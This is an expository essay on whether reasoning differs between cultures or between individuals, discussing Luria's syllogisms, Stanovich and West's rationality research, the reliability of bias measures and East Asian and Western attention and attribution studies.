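The researchers began with long conversations in tea houses or around a campfire and introduced the problems as riddles, because tests from a stranger might have made people suspicious. An assistant took notes nearby.

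A syllogism is an argument in which two premises together imply a conclusion. Some of Luria's syllogisms applied familiar facts to an unfamiliar place. For example, he told villagers that cotton grows well where it is hot and dry and that England is cold and damp, then asked whether cotton could grow in England. Others were about things the villagers had never seen. In one, he told them that every bear in the snowy far north is white and that Novaya Zemlya is in that region, then asked what colour the bears there were. He asked people to repeat each problem before answering, to make sure they had taken in the premises.

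The least educated people often would not answer even the question about cotton, because they had never been to England. When the experimenter asked what his words implied, they reluctantly gave the right answer, but they almost always refused to draw a conclusion about the bears. People with some education solved both kinds of problem immediately. Luria's memoir gives no counts, so it is hard to tell how much the groups differed.

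One 37-year-old villager said that he had seen a black bear and no other kind. He might believe an old man who had seen a white one, but he could not say himself. A young Uzbek who was listening said the experimenter's words meant that the bears must be white. The villager replied, "What the cock knows how to do, he does," and did not change his answer.

Luria concluded that such people had not acquired the syllogism as a tool for reasoning. He thought they distrusted premises that did not come from their own experience and did not treat those premises as general, so they heard a syllogism as three unconnected statements. But he also found that they reasoned very well about practical matters, drawing all the conclusions that logic requires.

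A charitable interpreter would say that the villager thought the stranger wanted him to vouch for a fact about bears. This was sensible, because outside school people rarely ask a question just to see whether you can combine two sentences. His refusal was also a good deduction. He said that only someone who had been there could answer, and he had not been there, so he could not answer. To argue like this, he had to be able to apply a general statement to a particular case.

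This interpretation does not explain everything Luria saw. One problem began "Precious metals do not rust. Gold is a precious metal." When Luria asked people to repeat it, one said that precious metals rust and that precious gold rusts. Nobody had yet asked this person to vouch for anything. The person may simply have misremembered some odd sentences, but the mistake fits Luria's own explanation at least as well.

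Luria also could not tell which part of the villagers' way of life mattered because, as Burnett and Medin (2008) point out in *Reasoning Across Cultures*, his groups differed in schooling, literacy, work and outlook all at once. The psychologists Michael Cole and Sylvia Scribner thought schooling, or experience of complex planning, was a more likely cause than literacy. They could separate schooling from literacy among the Vai of Liberia, who have a script that people learn outside school, and the results gave their view some support. Critics replied that the kind of literacy people learn for school may still be what matters. Settling that would require finding people who had been to school but could not read.

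Scribner proposed in 1977 that people without schooling have an "empirical bias", a tendency to answer from experience, and that schooling makes people more ready to reason from whatever premises they are given. On this account, the villagers differed from educated people in their habits of reasoning. Cole and Scribner had already reported seeing no evidence of a "primitive" logic.

If they were right, reframing a problem should help people who had never been to school. In *Reasoning From Unfamiliar Premises*, Dias, Roazzi and Harris (2005) tested two groups of adults, one illiterate and unschooled and the other with limited schooling. Each problem had a premise that was about something unknown or contradicted everyday experience. With only a minimal prompt, both groups answered from experience, as Luria's villagers had. When asked to think of the premises as describing a distant planet,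 both groups reasoned accurately and gave the premises as their reasons. Nobody has experience of a distant planet, so the villager's reason for refusing, that he had not seen the bears himself, no longer applied. The instruction did not teach any logic, so these adults must already have been able to draw the conclusions.

Even so, Burnett and Medin note that the schooled adults still did better than the unschooled ones. They suggest that schooling, or something that goes with it, gives people a lasting readiness to reason from suppositions. The results with the planet show that people shared a competence but did not use it equally well.

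Make-believe has a similar effect on children. In the three experiments of *Reality or Fantasy*, children solved more syllogisms that contradicted what they knew when the premises were part of a game with toys than when an experimenter stated them. In *Logical reasoning and fantasy contexts*, Dias, Roazzi and colleagues (2005) gave make-believe problems to three groups of five-year-olds: middle-class schoolchildren in England, middle-class schoolchildren in Brazil, and poor Brazilian children who had never been to school. With this framing, the difference between schooled and unschooled children disappeared. Toys may simply make the premises easier to take in, so the games are weaker evidence about construal than the distant planet, but they are still evidence that reasoning from false premises does not depend on going to school.

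### Can construal explain away any result?

Someone determined to find people alike can always suggest that one group misunderstood the question, and Stich accuses Nagel of something close to this. Nagel and her colleagues found no link between ethnicity and judgements about knowledge across eight stories. On a ninth, a Gettier case that Weinberg and colleagues had used, South Asian participants attributed knowledge more often than white participants did. Nagel suggested that the groups may have engaged differently with that story. Stich asks whether anyone measured their engagement. He counts ten uses of "may" in eight pages, all casting doubt on results that did not suit her. Almost every experiment leaves such possibilities open, so he thinks they are too easy to raise as objections.

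Nagel replies that it is reasonable to be more suspicious of a result when it conflicts with a large body of other evidence. She doubted a 2009 conference report that men and women differ in their judgements about knowledge, because research on mindreading had found no significant difference between the sexes. The same researchers later reported no difference in judgements about knowledge either. She compares herself to a physicist who sees a hammer land before a feather and attributes this to air resistance instead of rejecting the theory of gravity.

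Physicists are justified in attributing the feather's slow fall to air because they can pump the air out and drop the feather again. An appeal to construal should be testable in the same way. It should predict which rewording will remove the difference between groups, and why that rewording will help one group more than the other. If the villager refused because he would not vouch for bears he had never seen, setting the problem on a distant planet should help him, and telling him to concentrate should not. If a story bored the South Asian students, they should do worse on questions about its plot, and a livelier story should close the gap. When a predicted rewording fails, a defender can always suggest another construal, but each failure makes the next suggestion less believable. Stich himself says that new wordings and better controls can test most explanations of this sort.

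The syllogisms show that the details of the rewording matter. Luria's experimenter repeatedly asked the villager what his words implied, but this did not lead him to draw the conclusion. Results from syllogisms set on a distant planet suggest that construal nevertheless plays a part. If it were the whole explanation, however, the distant-planet setting should also have closed the gap between schooled and unschooled adults, and it did not.

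The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West tested construals in another way, by looking at whether more able participants were more likely to give the standard answer.

### What the three views predict

The three views make different predictions about the experiments, at least in their stronger forms.

| What researchers can check | Peoples reason differently | People share one competence | Individuals differ most |
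|---|---|---|---|
| The gap between groups when everyone understands the task in the same way | It remains | It shrinks to little or nothing | It is small compared with the spread within each group |
| The effect of hints and familiar materials | They help little where a people lacks the procedure | They bring the groups together | They help some members of every group more than others |
| The same person on several tasks | She follows her group's pattern | Her errors depend on the wording and the materials | Her bias susceptibility stays fairly steady |
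| Judgements about who knows what | Majorities in different groups disagree, even after reflection | Majorities agree | Each group is divided |

The predictions in the first two columns are more similar if culture affects only people's habits. If East Asians and Americans differ only in which way of reasoning they try first, hints should help in this case too, and a gap should appear mainly when people answer without hints.

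## The case that the important differences lie between individuals

Only five of 128 students solved the selection task with circles. Most discussions of that result are about the other 123, but Stanovich and West thought the five mattered too. On almost every well-known reasoning problem, some people without special training give the answer that experts call correct, though this can't be seen from an average. Some ordinary people therefore agree with the experts in what seems to be a dispute between experts and ordinary people. In the late 1990s Stanovich and West studied how people who get these problems right differ from those who get them wrong, and in 2000 they used the results to argue that some people really are more rational than others.

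Kahneman once joked that defenders of human rationality have a kit of excuses for people accused of errors: "temporary insanity, a difficult childhood, entrapment, or judicial mistakes". Stanovich and West took these excuses seriously and worked out what evidence to expect if each were true.

| Explanation of the error | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| A slip: the person's attention or memory failed for a moment | Errors on one task do not predict errors on another |
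| A limit of computation: the problem needs more mental capacity than the person has | People with more cognitive ability make fewer errors |
| The wrong norm: the experimenter is using an unsuitable normative model | Able people give the "correct" answer no more often than others, and perhaps less often |
| A different construal: the person has correctly answered another question | Able people read the problem in that other way at least as often as anyone else |

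A charitable interpreter could use any of these. If none fits, the remaining possibility is that some people reason worse than others even when they are able to do better.

### Slips and limits

A correlation measures how well one set of scores predicts another. It is 0 when one score doesn't help predict the other, and 1 when higher scores on one perfectly predict higher scores on the other. The eight tasks that Stanovich and West gave to university students in two experiments correlated with one another at about .25 to .40. If every error were a momentary slip, the correlations would be close to 0, because a student who loses concentration over a syllogism has no special reason to lose it again over a question about buying a car. A student who is always inattentive would also make errors on many tasks, but Stanovich and West count such a permanent weakness as a limit of computation.

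To test for such limits, they compared the students' answers with their scores on the SAT, an American university admissions exam that they used as a measure of cognitive ability.

| Task | What the student had to do, or the error | Correlation with SAT, first experiment (about 180 students) | Second experiment (about 530 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | Judge whether a conclusion follows, even if it is absurd ("whales walk") | .47 | .41 |
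| Selection task | Choose the cards that could break the rule | .39 | not used |
| Statistical reasoning | Trust a large survey of car owners over one friend's story | .35 | .38 |
| Argument evaluation | Judge an argument apart from one's own opinion | .36 | .37 |
| Covariation | Judge from a table of counts whether two things go together | not used | .24 |
| Hypothesis testing bias | Error: changing several things at once in a test | not used | −.22 |
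| If-only bias | Error: judging a decision worse because a better result is easy to imagine | not used | −.21 |
| Outcome bias | Error: judging a decision by how it turned out | not used | −.17 |

The last three correlations are negative because a high score on those tasks means more bias, so students with higher SAT scores did better by the usual standard on every task in the table. When Stanovich and West combined the scores from the second experiment, the correlation rose to .55. Ability accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the syllogism scores but only 3% of the variation in outcome bias. These figures are probably too low for the population as a whole, because university students differ less in ability than people in general.

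Limits of computation are therefore part of the explanation, but not all of it. On every task, some students whose ability was below the average for their university gave the correct answer, while 82% of the students in the top quarter for ability failed a version of the selection task. Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, give an example in which the calculation is easy. A bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Many people say 10 pence, including large numbers of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard. The answer is 5 pence. These students could have found their mistake by checking the sum, but they did not check it.

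Stanovich and West also removed from each score the part that cognitive ability predicts. The remainders still correlated across tasks and with questionnaires about thinking styles, such as how open people are to evidence against their own beliefs. Random slips and limited capacity would not produce this pattern. It is also evidence against a strict form of charity, such as Dennett's recommendation to predict what people will do by assuming that they are ideally rational. Stanovich and West reply that we predict better if we assume that some people are less rational than others.

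### An independent sign of the right answer

In the two remaining excuses, the experimenter is at fault. Testing them requires evidence about which answer is right that does not depend on the experimenter's judgement. Stanovich and West found a way to get it in a 1974 paper by the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky: people who understand a sound principle better should be more willing to accept it. Stanovich and West call this the understanding/acceptance principle. If people move towards one answer as they understand a problem better, that supports the norm behind the answer. Researchers can test for this by comparing more and less able people, or by explaining the arguments to people and seeing whether they change their minds.

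Critics of the usual norms had already argued this way. Cohen defended the caution people showed in one kind of probability experiment on the grounds that intelligent people were just as cautious. The psychologist N. E. Wetherick rejected the standard solution to the selection task. He wrote in 1971 that the problem would deserve study if the people who gave that solution were more intelligent, but that he had seen no evidence of this.

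Stanovich and West supplied the evidence with a version of the task about travel destinations. The 17 students who chose the standard cards had an average SAT score of 1,270, compared with 1,187 for the 197 who did not. The difference was about 0.8 standard deviations, though with only 17 students in one group the true figure could be as low as 0.3. Students who chose the two cards named in the rule averaged only 1,195, although some psychologists think that people who make this choice are sensibly treating the task as a search for evidence rather than a logic puzzle.

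Results were similar for the Linda problem, probably the most disputed in the field. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and bright, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. People rank several statements about her by probability, and most rank "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". As with the Republican lawyer, this cannot be right if they take the words literally. Several critics suggest that people take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and *not* a feminist, which is a natural reading when the two statements appear in the same list. If this is the more intelligent reading, more able students should be more likely to rank the longer statement higher. Of 150 students, 121 ranked it higher, and they averaged 82 points lower on the SAT than the other 29.

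In a third case, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. When people are told that one programme will certainly save 200 of them, many prefer it to a gamble with the same average result. When they are told instead that 400 will certainly die under that programme, many prefer the gamble, although the options are the same. Critics point out that people may read "200 will be saved" as "200 or more". Stanovich and West showed students both descriptions, and those who chose consistently were more able than those who did not. On some other problems of this kind, the two groups did not differ in ability.

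Ability mattered much less when nobody disputed what the question meant. One such version of the selection task asks how to check that everyone drinking beer is over 21. Most students succeeded, and they scored only about a third of a standard deviation higher on the SAT than those who failed. With a rule about which sales a shop manager must approve, the difference was not statistically significant.

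### Where the abler students missed the standard answer

On some problems, the correlation with cognitive ability disappeared or changed sign. This makes the understanding/acceptance principle more credible, because it would be suspect if it always supported the experimenter's answer. Cognitive ability was unrelated to the false consensus effect, in which people overestimate how many others share their opinions, and almost unrelated to overconfidence.

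The correlation with cognitive ability changed sign on a problem about taxis. In a city, 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness to a hit-and-run accident says that the cab was Blue, and tests show that the witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. Out of 100 cabs, the witness would call 12 of the 15 Blue ones Blue, but also 17 of the 85 Green ones. So the probability that the cab was Blue is 12 out of 29, or 41%. Students who largely ignored the proportions of cabs and gave an answer above 70% had more cognitive ability than those who gave an answer near 41%.

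The same thing happened with a problem about a medical test. One person in a thousand has a virus. The test always detects it, but also gives a positive result for 5% of the people who do not have it. If someone chosen at random tests positive, the chance that they have the virus is about 2%, because testing a thousand people would produce one true positive and about fifty false ones. Students who put the chance above 90% had more ability than those who put it below 10%.

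Stanovich and West took these reversals as a reason to doubt the norm. They may be right about the taxis, since Green cabs' share of a city's cabs need not match their share of the cabs in accidents at night. But in the medical problem the person is chosen at random, so the 2% follows from counting. In 2014, Stanovich and West used this problem as an example of the mistakes people make when they have not learned about probability, and they called 2% the correct answer without reservation. If 2% is correct, the abler students favoured a wrong answer, and the understanding/acceptance principle led to the wrong conclusion. The wording may explain this, since the pattern partly reversed when Stanovich and West removed the confusing term "false positive rate".

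### Explaining the arguments

Slovic and Tversky used the other method and explained the arguments to people. They tested the sure-thing principle, a part of expected utility theory under which you should ignore any event in which your options would give you the same result. Suppose you will draw one of a hundred numbered tickets. The safe option pays €10 on tickets 1 to 25, while the risky option pays €15 on tickets 1 to 20 and nothing on 21 to 25. Both options also pay €10 on the other 75 tickets in the first problem, and nothing on them in the second. Under the principle, you should choose the same option in both problems. The economist Maurice Allais thought it reasonable to take the safe option in the first problem, where it guarantees €10, and the risky one in the second, where you will probably win nothing anyway. In 1952 Allais put problems of this type to Leonard Savage, whose own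 theory includes the principle, and Savage's choices violated it. On reflection, Savage decided he had made a mistake.

Unlike him, most of Slovic and Tversky's participants continued to break the principle after reading the arguments, but there were only 29 of them and no real money was at stake. Economists have since repeated the experiment online with 147 volunteers from the University of Osnabrück, who played for money. Each volunteer made the two choices, read an argument against those choices, and chose again. Sixty volunteers broke the principle before reading the arguments and 61 did so afterwards. At first, the two possible ways of breaking it were about equally common, but afterwards 50 of the 61 chose as Allais recommended.

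The economists concluded that Allais's argument was more persuasive, because 31 people switched from obeying the principle to his pattern and only 16 switched the other way. But more people had read his argument. Of the 87 who read it, 36% adopted his pattern, while 53% of the 60 who read Savage's argument adopted the principle. By either measure, the arguments did not lead everyone to the same answer.

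Another experiment, reported by the economists Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck in 2022, gives Savage more support. In it, 83% of participants wanted their choices to obey the sure-thing principle, but most of these people then broke it. When they saw the conflict, 34% changed their choices, 16% gave up the principle, and half did neither. Those who resolved the conflict therefore favoured Savage by about two to one. In 1999, Stanovich and West explained the standard answers to the taxi and medical problems to students, who showed no strong tendency to adopt them.

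### Do able people just read the question as the experimenter does?

Hardman (2001), in *The understanding/acceptance principle*, objects that there is little evidence that the principle can be used to decide between rival norms. The results on the sure-thing principle support this objection. Others object that the understanding/acceptance principle derives an "ought" from an "is", because a fact about who gives an answer cannot make the answer right. This objection seems less serious, because Stanovich and West can treat the agreement of able people as evidence about which answer is right without claiming that it makes the answer right, just as we might trust the majority of good mathematicians about a proof we cannot follow.

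A more damaging possibility is that able students simply understand the questions as the experimenter does. The SAT rewards people for taking a problem exactly as written and ignoring everything else they know, which the Linda problem also requires. A student with years of practice at such exams will take "Linda is a bank teller" literally, whether or not that is the better reading. This objection explains why differences in ability were large when people disputed how to read the problem and small when they did not. When Stanovich and West rephrased problems like Linda's to ask how many people in a group fit each description, fewer students made the error, and the difference in ability between those who made it and those who did not largely disappeared.

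Stanovich and West accept much of this. On their account, people have a fast, automatic way of thinking that places a problem in its social setting and infers what the speaker means, and a slower, deliberate way that ignores the setting. SAT scores mainly reflect the deliberate kind. They argue that the deliberate kind serves people better because modern life increasingly demands abstraction, and note that tests of abstract thinking predict earnings. They also suggest that people sometimes reinterpret a problem because they can't solve the intended one, for example by treating the selection task as a search for evidence when the logic is too hard.

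On the taxi and medical problems, the abler students did not give the experimenter's answers, which counts against the simplest version of the objection. But how useful abstraction is depends on where people live. It helps a student in Virginia more than it would have helped Luria's villager. All of Stanovich and West's participants came from Western societies, and they warn that tests like the SAT do not measure cognitive ability in other cultures. Their method can therefore show which answer abler Western students prefer, but it cannot independently settle a dispute between cultures about how to understand a question.

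### How closely bias goes with intelligence

Even among Western students, intelligence predicts bias poorly. Stanovich and West put its correlation with several kinds of probabilistic and scientific reasoning at roughly .20 to .35. If both sets of scores form bell curves, the more intelligent of two people chosen at random will also be the better reasoner about 56% of the time at the lower correlation and 61% at the higher one, compared with 50% by chance.

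Myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence in favour of one's own side, is almost unrelated to intelligence. In one experiment, Stanovich and West told some participants that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and 78% wanted the United States to ban it. They told others that the American-made Ford Explorer was just as dangerous and that Germany was considering a ban, which only 51% supported. The bias was as large among participants of above-average intelligence as among the rest. In another study, Stanovich and West found myside bias on 15 issues (smokers, for example, were less ready to admit that second-hand smoke is harmful), and it was no smaller among the abler students on any of them.

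The design of these experiments can affect how strongly bias is related to intelligence. In the car experiment, each participant saw only one version, so nobody could notice the inconsistency and no individual had a bias score. The researchers could only compare the size of the gap between versions in more and less able groups. The relation to intelligence is also weak when they use this design to study framing, anchoring (letting an arbitrary number pull an estimate towards it) or the Linda problem. But more able students did better on the Linda problem when both statements appeared in one list.

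Stanovich and West think that ability helps people suppress a tempting answer once they have a cue that they need to. In their syllogism tasks, they instruct people to accept premises such as "All things that are smoked are good for the health", and people with higher ability do this better. The question about the German car includes no instruction to set loyalties aside. If this explanation is right, a warning will help some people more than others, as we would expect if the important differences lie between individuals. But the syllogisms and the car question also differ in other ways, so a better test would give people the same question with and without a warning.

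Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021) found a stronger relation in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*. They gave 331 people with a wide range of ability a selection task, a test of the error in the Linda problem and two tests of how far people neglect background proportions, such as the share of Green cabs. They then estimated latent variables, which represent what several tests have in common after the random error in each is removed. The latent variable for rationality correlated at .54 with the one for general intelligence, which is strong but leaves about 70% of the variation in rationality unexplained.

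Attention control is the ability to keep to a goal and resist an automatic response. One test of it requires people to look away from a flickering star. Attention control correlated with rationality at .49 and seems to explain part of the link between rationality and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems. People who can avoid looking at the star are plausibly also better at resisting the automatic answer "10 pence".

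### Why an unreliable score caps any correlation

The difference between .20 and .54 may be due more to the tests than to the people. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people. The rest is measurement error, such as lucky guesses and misread questions.

Suppose people's real susceptibility to framing has a variance of 1 (variance is the square of the standard deviation), and luck adds another 1 to the variance of their scores. The reliability is then 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5. Now give the same people a second, equally noisy test of exactly the same susceptibility. Luck on one test has nothing to do with luck on the other, so the two scores share only half their variance and correlate at 0.5, even though the tests measure the same thing. In general:

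observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first test × reliability of the second)

If the true correlation between a bias and intelligence is .50 and the intelligence test has a reliability of .9, the observed correlation will be about .34 when the bias test has a reliability of .5, and only .24 when its reliability is .25. Differences in test reliability could therefore produce most of the range that Stanovich and West report, even if the true correlation were the same throughout. They say that substantial differences between intelligence and rationality remain after correcting for this, and the result from Burgoyne and colleagues is consistent with that.

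Some bias scores are very unreliable. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* (Berthet, 2021) reviews studies that gave people one item for each of many biases and added up the results. One total based on 15 tasks had a reliability of .48 (Cronbach's alpha), an estimate that depends on how strongly the items correlate with one another. With 15 tasks, an alpha of .48 means that the average correlation between tasks was only about .06. Two parallel tests of 13 tasks each had reliabilities of .37 and .23, so their totals would be expected to correlate at no more than about .29 even if they measured exactly the same thing.

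Low agreement of this kind may arise because single items are too noisy or because the biases have little to do with one another. Aczel, Bago and colleagues, in *Measuring individual differences in decision biases*, question a more basic assumption, that different versions of a task for the same bias are interchangeable. If they are not, two researchers who both claim to measure framing may be measuring different things.

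Longer tests are more reliable. In one study that Berthet reviews, researchers used several items for each of seven biases, and reliability was above .70, the conventional minimum, for all except hindsight bias. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* (2023) draws on 108 studies of 41 biases and finds that reported reliabilities are usually above .70, though repeatedly low for framing and for the sunk cost fallacy, which is carrying on with something because of what one has already spent. But only 14 of the 78 studies that used several items reported any reliability, and researchers may be less inclined to publish low ones. Researchers had measured eleven of the biases only with single items, so it is impossible to check whether people answer consistently across items.

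Myside bias is one of the eleven, so noise could be obscuring some relation to intelligence, but probably not a strong one. Even with noise weakening the relation, if more intelligent people were clearly less biased, they should have shown less bias on at least some of the 15 issues.

Tasks that test the most famous biases are also likely to measure individual differences poorly, because psychologists chose them for producing an error in nearly everyone. That leaves little real difference between people to measure, so even a modest amount of luck makes up much of the variation in scores.

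### One trait or several?

If some people were generally more prone to bias than others, a person who showed one bias would tend to show the rest. Psychologists test this with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits, or factors, that could explain the correlations among many tests. They find a general factor for intelligence because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

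Berthet concludes that biases show no such general factor. Correlations between biases are low, and in several studies it takes at least two factors to explain them. Most of the tests in one of these, the study of seven biases, were reliable, so noise does not fully explain the low correlations. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* reports more mixed findings. A few studies, including Stanovich and West's early work and a 2022 study by Erceg and colleagues, support a single factor, but more studies find several. Erceg and colleagues' single factor is less secure because some of their bias scores were unreliable.

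Whether researchers find a general reasoning competence depends partly on which tasks they include. Scores on the Adult Decision-Making Competence test, which covers framing, overconfidence, sunk costs and three other skills, had seemed to reflect one general competence. In 2022 Berthet and colleagues added four more bias tasks and made sure that the scores were reliable, and the evidence for a general competence disappeared. Burgoyne and colleagues similarly found a common ability behind some of their tests but not all. Three of their four tests concerned probability, and they point out that scores on such tests might correlate without any general rationality behind them.

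It seems best to speak of susceptibility to particular biases. Performance on different logic and probability problems is somewhat correlated, and it also correlates with intelligence. Myside bias does not correlate with either, so someone who answers the Linda problem correctly may still be as partisan as anyone else when judging cars.

Even susceptibility to a particular bias is only fairly steady. When people took the decision-making test again, their scores correlated with their earlier ones at about .50. It is also unclear how much the scores matter outside the laboratory. The original researchers found that people with better scores reported fewer bad outcomes, from bankruptcy to renting a film and never watching it, even after controlling for cognitive ability. Erceg and colleagues found no such link, and in their data conscientiousness and emotional stability predicted outcomes better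 than the scores did.

None of these studies compares the differences between individuals with the differences between cultures, because nearly all of them look at people within one society. In such a comparison, noisy tests will make individual differences look larger relative to cultural ones. Suppose the true difference between two peoples in some bias is half a standard deviation, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. If the test has a reliability of .5 within each group, half the variation in scores within each group is due to chance, which widens the spread without moving the averages. The measured difference then falls to about 0.35 standard deviations and accounts for only 3% of the variation.

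## East Asian and Western reasoning compared task by task

Nisbett and his collaborators traced differences in thought to social life, and their theory predicts how East Asians and Westerners will do on particular tasks. Psychologists have been running such tasks since the 1990s. Some measure attention, such as where people look in a picture and what they remember of it. Others measure reasoning, by testing how people explain an action, sort objects, judge an argument or respond to claims that conflict. Only the reasoning tasks bear directly on rationality. Two people who look at different parts of a picture take in different information, but neither has made a mistake, because no normative model covers how long to look at each part.

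### Attention to the background

In 2001, Takahiko Masuda and Richard Nisbett reported an experiment with animated underwater scenes. Some forty students at Kyoto University and a similar number at the University of Michigan watched large, bright fish swim among plants, rocks and smaller creatures, and then described what they had seen. Both groups said a similar amount about the large fish, but the Japanese gave 60% more information about the background. In a second experiment, people had to recognise animals they had seen earlier. Japanese and Americans did equally well when an animal appeared in its original setting, but the Americans did better than the Japanese when the setting was new.

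The descriptions may show only what people think is worth mentioning. Chua, Boland and Nisbett (2005), in *Cultural variation in eye movements during scene perception*, therefore recorded eye movements, which people hardly notice making. They showed American and Chinese graduate students at Michigan 36 pictures, each with one animal or object against a detailed background. The students saw each picture for three seconds while they said how much they liked it. Usable data came from 21 Americans and 24 Chinese. The Americans looked at the animal or object 118 milliseconds sooner, and the Chinese looked at the background more often. The difference in timing is about 0.7 standard deviations, but with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.3.

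Chua and colleagues concluded that cultural differences in memory probably begin with where people look, but their data give this little support. The Chinese students had more trouble recognising objects on new backgrounds, but the students whose eyes wandered most did not reliably have the most trouble. Only two of the 18 correlations between eye movements and memory came close to significance, and neither made much sense.

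Keith Rayner, a specialist in eye movements, and his colleagues soon reported little sign that culture affects how people look at scenes. In 2009 his group tested Chinese and American participants with Chua's pictures and again found no difference. But Goh, Tan and Park (2009), in *Culture Modulates Eye-Movements to Visual Novelty*, found that changes to the objects in a picture affected Americans' gaze more than that of Chinese Singaporeans. Lee, Greene and colleagues (2016), in *Differences in Sequential Eye Movement Behavior between Taiwanese and American Viewers*, asked people to judge the expression on one face in a row, and the Taiwanese spent more of their time than the Americans looking at the neighbouring faces. *Cultural variations in global and local attention and eye-movement patterns* compared Czech and Taiwanese students, partly to test predictions drawn from Chua's results.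 The Czechs looked relatively more often at the main objects and the Taiwanese spent longer on the background, but the differences were less systematic than the theory predicts.

The task may explain part of the disagreement. Senzaki, Masuda and Ishii (2014) found that European Canadians and Japanese attended to moving objects in much the same way when they only watched a scene, but differed when they had to tell a story about it. This would account for the results with the fish scenes, which people had to describe, but not those with Chua's pictures, which people only had to rate. The finding also suggests that people learn from their culture how to describe a scene, and that they look for whatever they will need to mention.

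Results from children are compatible with this. *The Communication of Culturally Dominant Modes of Attention from Parents to Children* used the fish-scene task with Canadian and Japanese children and found no difference between the two groups at any age when the children worked alone. The task is hard for young children, who must remember a scene and put it into words. In *Cognitive diversity in context*, Carstensen reports that American and Chinese children differ from an early age on an easier picture-description task, but less than adults do.

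Simpler tests of attention have mostly failed to show differences between the groups. In the rod-and-frame test, people have to set a rod upright inside a tilted frame. Nisbett's group reported in 2000 that the frame misled Chinese participants more than Americans. A later experiment, described in Neuroscience News' *Some Claim Culture Affects Our Basic Visual Perception*, found no difference between people of East Asian and Western European descent. It did find the known effect that the tilt misleads women more than men, so the test was sensitive enough to detect at least one group difference. *Do Easterners and Westerners Differ in Visual Cognition?* (Hakim, Simons and colleagues, 2017) reports a preregistered replication, with methods and analysis fixed in advance. It repeated three well-known comparisons with larger samples than the originals and found little evidence of robust differences.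 Its Asian participants were living in the United States and might have picked up American habits, but Chua's Asian participants were living there too.

In another common test, people see a large letter made up of small ones, and researchers measure which they identify faster. *Task‐specific associations between holistic processing and individual differences in face memory* used this test with about 200 people and found a slightly stronger preference for the large pattern among East Asians (*d* = 0.22). The difference was not significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a true difference of up to half a standard deviation. *Evidence Against Effects of Cultural Group and Prior Knowledge on Feature Binding* tested whether Easterners tie an object to its background more automatically in short-term memory, as the recognition experiments seemed to imply, and found evidence that they do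 not.

The widest comparison covers 993 university students in eleven countries. According to the University of the Philippines' *Multi-site study finds no clear proof that “Western” respondents favor analytic thinking* (2026), David Lacko and colleagues gave them tests of this kind. In one, students looked for a shape hidden in a larger pattern. The researchers found no clear divide between East and West, and the Filipino students closely resembled the Slovak ones. However, the study did not include the United States, and Taiwan was its only East Asian society. The result is strong evidence against dividing the whole world into holistic and analytic halves, but much weaker evidence about differences between China and the United States.

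### Explaining behaviour by character or by situation

In 1994 Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng compared newspaper reports of two mass shootings in the United States, one by a Chinese physics student and the other by an American postal worker. Reporters for *The New York Times* wrote more about the killers' characters, such as a bad temper or an unstable mind. Reporters for a Chinese-language newspaper in New York wrote more about circumstances, such as a quarrel with a supervisor or the loss of a job. The pattern held for both killers, so the reporters were not just excusing a member of their own group. Chinese and American students differed in the same way when they watched cartoons of a fish swimming ahead of a group. Americans tended to think the fish was leading, while Chinese students were more likely to think the others were chasing it. The groups did not differ when they explained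 the movements of inanimate objects.

None of this shows that either side was wrong, because nobody knows how much of a murder is due to character. A better test of reasoning needs a case in which the situation plainly explains what someone did, so psychologists use an essay whose author had no choice about which side to argue. Readers who still think the author believes what the essay argues show correspondence bias, a form of the fundamental attribution error.

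Yuri Miyamoto and Shinobu Kitayama gave 58 American and 49 Japanese students an essay for or against the death penalty, and told them that the writer had been assigned that position. Some of the essays were weak and so revealed little about the writer's own view. Students rated that view on a scale from 1 (against the death penalty) to 15 (for it). Americans who read a weak essay gave average ratings of 10.8 when it argued in favour and 3.3 when it argued against, while the Japanese ratings were 9.3 and 7.0. The bias towards taking the assigned position as the writer's own view was very large among the Americans (*d* = 2.47) and much smaller among the Japanese (*d* = 0.74), but each figure comes from about thirty people or fewer.

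In *Many Labs 2*, Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated this experiment and 27 others. Reviewers approved the procedures in advance, and 15,305 people in 36 countries and territories took part, about half of them in any one experiment. The essay task had 7,197 participants. Correspondence bias was large everywhere, with an effect size of 1.81 in samples from WEIRD countries and 1.84 in samples from less WEIRD ones.

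This refutes the idea that only Westerners make the error. It is weaker evidence about Japan, because the "less WEIRD" group was not all East Asian. Klein and colleagues scored each country on whether it is Western and on its wealth, schooling, industry and democracy, then divided the samples at the average score, so students in India fell into the less WEIRD group. In *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024) criticise the project for sampling mostly WEIRD people in every country, equating culture with country and treating an acronym as a theory. Their co-authors include Norenzayan, Heine and Henrich, who had argued for large cultural differences, but the criticism is fair. Miyamoto and Kitayama also replied, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Registered Replication Report*, that the cultural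 differences are systematic and have several aspects.

The project did detect a difference between Hong Kong and the United States in another experiment, in which people marked on a map of an imaginary city where a rich or a poor person would live. Americans put the rich person further north (*d* = 1.03) and people in Hong Kong put the rich person further south (*d* = 0.55), as an earlier study had found. Wealth in Hong Kong is concentrated in the south, whereas in American cities it is more often in the north. Both groups apparently reasoned from the city they knew best, so they differed in what they believed about cities rather than in how they reasoned.

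Earlier comparisons had suggested that East Asians are prone to correspondence bias. In 1999 Douglas Krull and colleagues found it to be about as strong among Chinese participants as among Americans. Incheol Choi and Nisbett had found the same for Koreans in 1998. However, when participants in that study first had to write an essay for an assigned side, using arguments they were given, the bias weakened among the Koreans but not among the Americans. If that result is sound, Koreans and Americans make the same mistake by default, but Koreans correct for it more when reminded that circumstances matter.

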